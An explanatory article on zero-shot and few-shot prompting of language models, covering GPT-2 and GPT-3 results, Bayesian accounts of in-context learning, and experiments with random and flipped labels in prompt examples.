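# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting: specifying tasks to language models without retraining

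## What it means to set a task in a prompt

Zero-shot and few-shot prompting are ways of giving a language model a task without retraining it. A language model is a program that continues text by computing what is likely to come next, given the words so far. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task in words. In few-shot prompting, the user shows the model a few solved examples, with or without a description. The model then uses the description or examples to handle a new case.

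The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers. It may contain an *instruction*, which describes the task, and *examples*, each of which pairs an input with the output the user wants. It ends with the *query*, the new input. Many papers call the examples "demonstrations" or "shots", and a zero-shot prompt has none.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

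The model computes the probabilities from the tokens and a very large set of stored numbers, called *weights* or parameters. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. During training, the model predicts the next token in a real passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After billions of these steps, the predictions are good. The developers then freeze the weights, and the model uses the same weights for every user, whether the task is translation or arithmetic.

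One frozen set of numbers can do many jobs because the prediction depends on everything earlier in the text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, start from the standard way of writing the probability of a text $s_1, \dots, s_n$ as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

A system built for a single task only has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general system has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, since the same English sentence might need translating or summarising. Earlier designers often built the task into the architecture, for instance with a separate component for each task. But a prompt can also state the task in words. If "translate to French" appears in the text before the query, ordinary next-token prediction is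 already conditioned on the task.

That explains how a prompt could set a task, but not why a model trained only to continue web pages should be any good at it. Radford and colleagues proposed that the model learns tasks because people often perform them in passing on web pages. One page in their training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and somewhat prefers the French "parfum". A model that can translate will predict that last word better than one that can't, so training on prediction rewards some skill at translation. The researchers had tried to remove non-English pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text. The model still translated French into English better than several systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences, though much worse than the best of them. Its translations from English into French were slightly worse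 than those produced by replacing words one by one.

### One task in four prompts

Suppose the task is to name a country's capital and the query is Peru. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction and the query:

```
Give the capital of the country.
Peru:
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single example:

```
Give the capital of the country.
Japan: Tokyo
Peru:
```

A few-shot prompt has several, and here they stand without the instruction:

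```
Japan: Tokyo
Kenya: Nairobi
Norway: Oslo
Peru:
```

A many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands (this particular task runs out of countries at roughly two hundred):

```
Japan: Tokyo
Kenya: Nairobi
Norway: Oslo
[a hundred more lines of the same kind]
Peru:
```

On its own, "Peru:" could open a recipe, a travel guide or a table of populations. The lines before it in the prompt make "Lima" by far the most likely continuation. This effect, in which the prompt changes what a model does without changing its weights, is called *in-context learning*. The word "learning" is a little loose here, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that zero-shot learning involves no learning in the traditional sense.

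How many examples a prompt can hold depends on the model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. GPT-3, the 2020 model that made few-shot prompting well known, had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. Later models have far longer windows. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that accuracy was still rising past 2,000 examples in experiments with contexts of up to 80,000 tokens. Some datasets now have too few examples to fill the window, as *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) describes.

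Older papers use "zero-shot" more loosely. Radford and colleagues used it to mean that the model had no training on the task, but their translation prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences, which makes it few-shot by the definitions here.

### The alternative: fine-tuning

Before prompting, the usual way to get a language model to do a task was *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on that task so that its weights change. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, this usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, which were laborious to collect. The paper also argues that a model with great capacity, trained on a narrow dataset, can learn accidental regularities in it and then fail elsewhere, and that people usually need only a sentence of instruction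 or a couple of examples to do a task.

Prompting can require far fewer examples than fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 outscored a fine-tuned BERT-Large with fewer than eight examples per task in its prompt, while BERT-Large had trained on 125,000. GPT-3 was also about 500 times larger, which makes the result less surprising, and the best fine-tuned system still scored 89.0 to GPT-3's 71.8.

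Fine-tuning and prompting also use computation at different times. Fine-tuning runs each training example forward through the network, then works backward to find how each weight should change, and repeats this many times. This takes a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once, and later queries can be short. Prompting needs only forward runs, but they must cover the whole prompt. With 64 examples of about the query's length, the model processes about 65 times as much text as the query alone, and does so again for the next query unless the software saves the intermediate results.

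Prompting also takes less storage than fine-tuning a whole model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fine-tuning all of them for ten tasks produces ten files of that size, although some methods train and store only a small add-on for each task. Prompting requires one copy of the model and ten short pieces of text.

### From "TL;DR:" to GPT-3

The first wide demonstration that a short piece of text could replace task-specific training came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word, using 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported results on question answering, summarisation and translation obtained "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way".

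Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one. People online write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of a long post. The researchers let GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. GPT-2 averaged 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it.

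These summaries were poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and GPT-2 often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. The useful result is the 6.4-point gap between the scores with and without the cue. The weights and articles were the same in both conditions, so the cue alone caused the gap.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it systematically with no examples, with one, and with as many as improved its results and fit in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their tests.

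| Test | What the model must do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Symbol removal | Recover a word with stray symbols between its letters | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

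Examples can clarify a task, as they did on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were valid continuations but not valid last words, because nothing in the text indicated that the sentence had to end there. For GPT-3, the researchers rewrote the task as fill-in-the-blank and included solved examples in the prompt, from which the model could infer that exactly one word was missing. GPT-3 did worse with one example in this format than with the plain passage and no examples, and the researchers guessed that it needs several examples to recognise the pattern. Some LAMBADA passages had leaked into GPT-3's training data, but removing them from the test changed the score by less than half a point.

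Adding examples to the prompt didn't always help. On the Winograd test, where the model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, few-shot GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about what guessing would give. The researchers tried several phrasings of that task, but none worked well.

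The benefit of examples depended heavily on model size. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on the same amount of text, and found that larger models often benefit more from examples. On WebQuestions, 64 examples raised the smallest model's score from 1.77% to 5.46% and the largest model's from 14.4% to 41.5%. On TriviaQA, however, examples added about 3 points for the smallest model, 16 for the one with 13 billion weights and only 7 for the largest, which already got most of its correct answers without examples. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0%.

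### Learning a task or recognising it

The examples in a prompt might teach the model something new, or they might only indicate which of its existing abilities the user wants. Brown and colleagues said they didn't know which, and thought the answer lay on a spectrum and could differ from task to task. The ability to translate has to come from training, because no one can learn French from a page of sentence pairs. They leaned towards thinking that the model does learn from the prompt when it unscrambles words or uses a made-up word after reading its definition.

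Their evidence for that was the kind of jump shown in the table's last row. GPT-3 could rarely remove the symbols without examples but usually could with them, and its training data was unlikely to have included such an artificial exercise, though they couldn't rule that out. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because WebQuestions scores also nearly tripled, and the 64 examples there can't have taught GPT-3 the answers to *other* questions. They must mostly have conveyed what sort of question was coming and what style of answer to give. A large gain from examples is therefore compatible with either account, and telling the two apart takes experiments that alter the examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* and found both processes at work.

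### Base models and post-trained models

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are *base models*, which means their developers trained them only to predict text. A base model has no particular tendency to do what a prompt asks. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, an OpenAI post from January 2022, gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then more requests like it. This output is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable prediction because such a request could easily come from a list of exercises.

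In the same post, InstructGPT responds to the request by starting to tell the story. InstructGPT is a *post-trained* version of GPT-3, meaning that it was trained further to follow instructions and satisfy users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how the developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then collected people's rankings of the model's own answers for another stage of training. In that stage, developers usually train a second model to predict the rankings and use its scores to adjust the first model's weights. Post-training is therefore a kind of fine-tuning, but the developer does it once to cover requests in general, and users still set their particular tasks by prompt. Millière and Buckner note that post-training especially improves zero-shot performance.

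The assistants most people use today are post-trained, but the classic few-shot results come from base models, so a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

Both kinds of prompt raise the questions of how a model with fixed weights infers the task from a few lines of text and how far anyone can rely on that inference. The capitals prompt gives some reason to ask the second question. Tokyo, Nairobi, Oslo and Lima are all the largest cities in their countries as well as the capitals, so a correct answer of Lima doesn't show whether the model was naming capitals or largest cities.

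## How examples narrow down the possible tasks

Adding the line "Australia: Canberra" to the capitals prompt would almost rule out naming the largest city as the task, since Sydney is larger than Canberra. Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for this kind of reasoning, gives each candidate explanation a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the explanation predicts the evidence. Many researchers explain in-context learning in these terms, but they disagree about whether language models follow Bayes' rule.

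### Training text as a mixture of tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known version of this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that every training document has a hidden *concept* that shapes it throughout. A short online biography, for example, usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can predict the later parts of a document better if it can infer the concept from the earlier parts. Training on many kinds of document therefore gives a model practice at inferring concepts, even though no one trains it to learn from examples.

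A few-shot prompt requires the same inference. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The whole prompt doesn't look much like a real biography, where "German" would rarely come right before "Mahatma Gandhi". But each line on its own does look like part of one, and the lines share a concept.

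For a prompt, the concept is the task. Call it $T$, and write $D$ for the examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its output. In the form that Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, use, the rule for updating is:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; P(T)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, T)$$

$P(T)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the task before any examples. On this account, it reflects how common that kind of text was in training. $P(y_i \mid x_i, T)$ is the probability of the $i$-th output given its input if $T$ is the task, and $\prod$ multiplies these probabilities over all the examples. $P(T \mid D)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of the task given the examples. $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing each task's result by the total for all tasks makes the posteriors add up to 1.

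The prediction for a query $x$ is then an average over tasks:

$$P(y \mid x, D)=\sum_{T} P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The model can therefore combine the predictions that each task makes for the answer $y$, giving more weight to the more probable tasks, without settling on one task. The same formula can include an instruction as a change to the prior, which is how *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats it.

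*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as *amortized* inference, meaning that training finds a rule for turning examples into predictions, and the model then reuses that rule without explicitly working through Bayes' formula. The account therefore doesn't require the network to contain a list of tasks with a probability for each. The learned rule can be very accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained small GPT-type networks on numerical prediction problems. On new problems of the same kind, the networks' predictions almost matched those of a full Bayesian calculation from the same data.

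### Two rules that fit one list of words

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) give an example that fits two tasks. The input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words that contain a "t" or the words with three letters.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the prior is 0.6 for the "t" rule and 0.4 for the three-letter rule, and that 5% of outputs are mistakes. Both rules produce the first list, so it has a probability of 0.95 under each. Multiplying both priors by 0.95 doesn't change their ratio, so the posteriors after the first example are still 0.6 and 0.4.

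Now add a second example, "The cat sat outside", with the output "The, cat, sat". The "t" rule would have included "outside". This output therefore has a probability of 0.95 under the three-letter rule but only 0.05 under the "t" rule, where it has to be a mistake. The first example's factor of 0.95 cancels, which leaves:

$$P(\text{three letters} \mid D)=\frac{0.4\times 0.95}{0.4\times 0.95+0.6\times 0.05}\approx 0.93$$

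In reality, the 5% would be split among many different wrong lists, so this particular list would be even less likely under the "t" rule, and the evidence would be stronger.

The shift matters when the two rules give different answers to the query. For example, if the query is "The dog sat quietly" and any mistaken answer is the list the other rule would give, the averaged prediction after the first example gives 59% to "The, sat, quietly" and 41% to "The, dog, sat". After the second example, it gives 88% to "The, dog, sat". Both rules give the same answer to the query "The cat sat", so doubt about the task does not affect the prediction.

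The arithmetic is easier with *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With $A$ for the three-letter rule and $B$ for the "t" rule:

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}$$

In natural logarithms, the prior contributes −0.405, the first example 0 and the second 2.944, for a total of 2.539. The formula $1/(1+e^{-2.539})$ converts this to a probability of 0.93. A third example that separated the rules equally well would raise the total by another 2.944 and the probability to 0.996.

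The number of examples matters less than whether they separate the candidate tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a controlled test of this using addition, subtraction and multiplication on the numbers 0 to 16, with results wrapping round to 0 after 16. The researchers varied how often an example distinguished the operations. When no example did, the evidence for one operation over another stayed at exactly zero, however many examples there were. Otherwise, it grew in proportion to the number of examples.

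Few everyday tasks need many examples by this measure. Honovich and colleagues found that five examples were typically enough to resolve the ambiguity in their 24 tasks, which included making plurals and rewriting sentences formally. At least four people out of five could describe the task correctly from five examples in all but one of the tasks.

Models were much worse at describing the tasks than at doing them. With five examples in the prompt, they could reach 80% accuracy or more on most of the tasks. The researchers then asked models to write an instruction that fitted the examples, and scored it by how well InstructGPT performed the task from that instruction alone. Instructions from people scored 66.4%, those from InstructGPT 43.6% and those from the original GPT-3 6.5%. A model can therefore use examples to narrow down a task without being able to describe it.

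### When the right task wins

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the most probable answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows. Their argument uses the same log odds to compare each wrong concept with the right one, averaging the evidence per example. If that average settles at a value that favours the right concept, the total evidence grows without limit as examples are added, and the wrong concept's share of the prediction shrinks towards zero.

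The unnatural joins between examples can make the right concept harder to identify. A jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under the right concept, and it might be less improbable under a wrong one. The proof therefore requires each example to provide more evidence for the right concept than the join can remove. Longer examples make this easier because every token can help distinguish the concepts, including the input tokens, which the simpler formula above takes as given. For example, a list of famous people's names suggests a biography before any nationality appears.

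To test the theory, the researchers generated an artificial language from five concepts and trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of it. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, because the network was never trained to tell concepts apart. It also failed when the prompt used a concept absent from the training text. Bayes' rule predicts this second failure, since a task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the evidence. Taken literally, the theory implies that examples can only select among tasks the model already has. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might still perform a new task by combining familiar parts, such as a known way of reordering words and a known subject matter.

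The artificial language also reproduced an oddity of GPT-3, which did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none. In some versions of the language, the first few examples lowered accuracy and later ones restored it. Xie and colleagues suspect that the few-shot format is distracting at first, until the examples provide enough evidence to outweigh the distraction.

### Learning curves in a real model

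The artificial language shows that Bayesian inference *can* produce in-context learning. To see whether it describes a real language model, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, changed as examples accumulated. They fitted this equation:

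$$\log\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ is the behaviour that the examples show, $B$ is the alternative and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ is the prior log odds, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples lose value. If $\alpha$ is zero, every example adds the same amount of evidence, as in the calculation with the two rules. A larger $\alpha$ makes the evidence *sub-linear*, so doubling the examples less than doubles the evidence. The researchers included $\alpha$ because earlier work had found that predictions improve more and more slowly as the context grows.

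With made-up values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the equation gives the following.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly moves at first, climbs steeply around 50% and then levels off. The evidence accumulates steadily, but when log odds are converted into probabilities, the same amount of evidence shifts a probability of 50% much further than one of 2%.

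One task was to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after reading examples in which the meanings of the three labels were swapped. The model's prior strongly favours the usual meanings, so it needs many examples before it adopts the swapped ones. On this task, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the probabilities the model gave to the swapped labels. Such relabelling is also a good test of which parts of an example a model uses.

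On the five main datasets, which consist of yes-or-no questions, the mean correlation between predicted and held-out behaviour was 0.98. This fit is impressive, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers also *steered* the model, pushing its internal activity towards or away from the behaviour, and modelled this as a shift in the prior. The held-out runs differed from the fitted ones in steering strength, so they don't test whether a curve fitted on short prompts can predict behaviour on long ones. The equation also has several adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts, which can be much smoother than the model's behaviour on any one prompt.

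The sub-linear term departs from the simple theory. For an ideal Bayesian, ten independent examples that all separate two tasks equally well provide ten times as much evidence as one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* did find this linear growth in its arithmetic test, but that setting is far simpler than a language model's usual work. The results from Llama are best read as showing that examples act like evidence that adds up and competes with a prior, but with each further example adding less, which Bayes' rule doesn't explain.

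### Errors from the model and errors from the prompt

A wrong answer can come from a model that makes poor use of the examples or from examples that leave the task open. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the two for tasks whose answers are numbers. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer, $M$ the model's prediction and $M^*$ the ideal prediction, which is the average answer under the posterior. The expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

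$$E\big[(f(x)-M)^2\big]=\underbrace{E\big[(M-M^*)^2\big]}_{\text{gap from the ideal}}+\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big]}_{\text{uncertainty about the task}}$$

Suppose the only example turns 2 into 4. The task might be "double it" or "add two", and say that both are equally probable. For the query 5, the answer is either 10 or 7. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 8.5, which is off by 1.5 either way, so its squared error is 2.25. A model that answers 8 has an expected squared error of 2.5. The extra 0.25 is the gap from the ideal, and better training could remove it. No training could remove the other 2.25, but one more example that turned 3 into 6 would. (A language model can give 7 and 10 a probability each, so it needn't answer 8.5, which is wrong under both tasks.)

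Wakayama and Suzuki proved that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as long as each example gives evidence, on average, against every wrong type. The remaining uncertainty is about details, such as which straight line fits the points once it is clear that the relationship is linear. They then trained a GPT-2-style network on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems. Its error closely followed that of an ideal predictor that had to infer the type, and after a few examples approached that of an ideal predictor given the type from the start.

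They conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure how well a model identifies the task, while tests with more examples measure how well it learns that task. That would help explain why examples seem to help with both. But the theory assumes that test problems come from the same mixture as the training problems, which no one can check for a model trained on the web. Their guarantee that training closes the gap also covers only a simplified network that averages its examples with equal weight and so, unlike real language models, can't respond to their order.

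### Whether real models follow Bayes' rule

The posterior in Bayes' formula can't depend on the order of the examples, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. But shuffling a prompt's examples often changes a language model's answer, which is a problem for the Bayesian account. Even with Xie and colleagues' artificial language, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same four examples. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) therefore treats models as only approximately Bayesian, and its method encourages predictions that don't depend on order.

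Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested another consequence of Bayes' rule, the *martingale property*. Under this property, a model learns nothing, on average, from data it made up itself. Suppose someone has no idea how biased a coin is, then sees 7 heads in 10 flips. Bayes' rule gives 8/12, or 0.667, as the probability of heads on the next flip. They then invent an eleventh flip, choosing heads with that probability. An invented head raises the estimate to 9/13, and an invented tail lowers it to 8/13. Heads is twice as likely as tails, so the average estimate is still 0.667.

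A failure of this property could matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for half the patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model's own simulated patients shift its predictions, the company's conclusion could depend on which patient it simulates first.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, all from 2023 or earlier. After 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

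The failures on long runs are weaker evidence because, as the researchers point out, the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the run. A model with a 1% chance of straying from the pattern at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The researchers therefore give more weight to short runs, and some models failed those too. Their main limitation, they say, is that all the data were simple and synthetic.

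In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary use by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Starting the text with a few answers that the model had given separately removed most of the drift. This weakens Falck and colleagues' conclusion only a little, because stable averages are necessary for the property but don't prove it, and a person who asks a question once gets an answer from the unstable early stage.

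Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break the rule and ask how much accuracy this costs. They measured the cost in bits, where one bit is the cost of predicting a fair coin flip. After 256 coin flips, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B cost 0.020 bits more than the ideal Bayesian ones, and those of the larger Qwen2.5-14B cost 0.011 bits more. (The researchers mixed 1% of random guessing into the predictions to keep any probability from reaching zero.)

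These losses are small, but after 256 flips almost any sensible method gives the same prediction, including counting how often heads came up. Short sequences are a better test. After four flips, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over different orders, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to those from plain counting. But plain counting is a weak baseline, because after four heads it gives tails a probability of zero. Adding one to each count avoids this, and the model's predictions were only 0.017 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to those from this method. This method is itself Bayesian, with a slightly different prior, so the comparison supports the claim that the model's predictions are sensibly cautious when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that the model uses any particular prior.

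Order effects also increase the loss more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging predictions over 16 orders of the examples barely reduced the loss. When Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from a set of text passages, averaging over the order of the passages reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token.

Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to the *positional encoding*, the signal that tells a network where each token is in the text. Small networks they trained without positional encoding gave the same predictions for every order. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each example cut the variation between orders about 21-fold on a prediction task where order was irrelevant, and raised the loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On another task, where the first example was the one that mattered, the same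 change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Most ordinary text is closer to the second case because the order of words and events carries meaning. Training on it therefore rewards sensitivity to position, even though this sensitivity is unnecessary for a set of shuffled examples.

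## Which parts of an example matter to the model

Examples give several clues to the task: the topic the inputs share, the set of labels the outputs come from, the format of the lines, and the pairing of each input with a particular output. All of these can count as evidence under Bayes' rule, so only experiments can show which ones a real model uses. Researchers change one clue, keep the others fixed and measure how the answers change. The table shows the main versions of this experiment for the task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

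| Version | An example in the prompt | Clues that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | A delightful film: positive | All of them |
| Random labels | A delightful film: positive or negative, by coin flip | Topic, label set, format |
| Flipped labels | A delightful film: negative | Topic, label set, format and a consistent but reversed pairing |
| Abstract labels | A delightful film: 1 | Topic, format and a consistent pairing |
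| Random words as labels | A delightful film: umbrella or carpet, by coin flip | Topic, format |
| Unrelated inputs | The ferry leaves at nine: positive or negative, by coin flip | Label set, format |

### Random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind suggested that the pairing of inputs with labels hardly matters. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million weights to GPT-3, on 26 datasets. All the tasks were classification or multiple choice, such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering questions, and the prompts normally had 16 examples. The researchers tested each model with two methods. The *direct* method picks the label that is most probable after the input. The *channel* method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

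Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, so the models kept most of the benefit of having examples. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple choice, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification. In tests with two of the models, scores barely rose after the first eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random.

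Other features of the examples mattered more. Taking the inputs from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, in which the model never has to produce a label. When the researchers listed only inputs or only labels, performance was about the same as with no examples, or worse.

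Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly learn the relationship between inputs and labels during training rather than from the prompt, and that the examples help them apply it. They also warned that their averages hide differences between datasets. On sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

### Evidence that the pairing matters

A model's predictions can change a lot without affecting its accuracy. If the probability of the correct label falls from 95% to 60%, the model still picks that label. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore also measured the probabilities. They repeated the random-label test with LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of examples from zero to as many as fit in the context window.

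When correct examples let a model do better than guessing, random labels almost always made its probabilities worse. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues give four possible reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It didn't measure probabilities, it mostly used 16 examples although the effect grows with more, and only one of its models had over 20 billion weights. On some tasks the models may also have been close to guessing already, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

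The researchers also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and had the models identify who wrote each one. A model may know in general how writing styles differ, but the names give no hint of which style belongs to which person, so it could learn that only from the examples. All the models except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat guessing, and the larger LLaMA-2 models did better than the smaller ones. This is strong evidence that models can learn a new pairing from a prompt.

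### Flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels are a harder test because the prompt contains a clear rule that contradicts the usual meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tried them on five families of models, using tasks with two possible answers and 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%.

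The large InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when its examples had correct labels and 22.5% when the labels were flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it followed the new rule most of the time. Small models' scores dropped only slightly, and even the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about 50%. The researchers concluded that only large models can override a label's usual meaning.

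Later results suggest that small models do respond to flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the ordinary label for 90.4% of film reviews. With eight flipped examples, it gave the ordinary label for 47.4% and the flipped one for 52.6%.

Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that few-shot prompts cannot flip labels in models of this size, partly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the ordinary label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. By the other measures, the model was about halfway between following the ordinary labels and following the flipped ones, and the effect was still growing as flipped examples were added. One flipped example lowered scores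 on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40. Bigelow and colleagues did get the same model to adopt swapped labels, but only with many examples.

Kossen and colleagues also found that models could follow flipped labels more often than chance, but with less certainty than ordinary labels, and the gap stopped shrinking as examples were added. A written warning that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples. The researchers concluded that preferences from training have a permanent effect. Their data can't fully establish this, because the tests had to stop when the context window was full. If each extra example adds less evidence than the last, as Bigelow and colleagues found, slow progress could look like a plateau.

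Post-training can make a model less responsive to flipped labels. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a base model from Google, with Flan-PaLM, a version trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. When all the labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below 50%. But text-davinci-002 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are also post-trained and both responded to flipped labels, so this isn't true of post-trained models in general.

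### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating *task recognition*, in which the model applies what it already knows to a familiar task, from *task learning*, in which it picks up a new relationship between inputs and labels. If a model used recognition alone, its prediction for a query $x$ would satisfy:

$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

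The left side includes the input-label pairs, while the right side includes only the set of inputs and the set of labels, so shuffling the labels among the inputs would not change the right side.

The researchers measured task recognition with random labels, task learning with abstract labels, and both together with correct labels. For the abstract labels, they removed all wording that described the task. They also reassigned the symbols for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to have a negative slant. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets.

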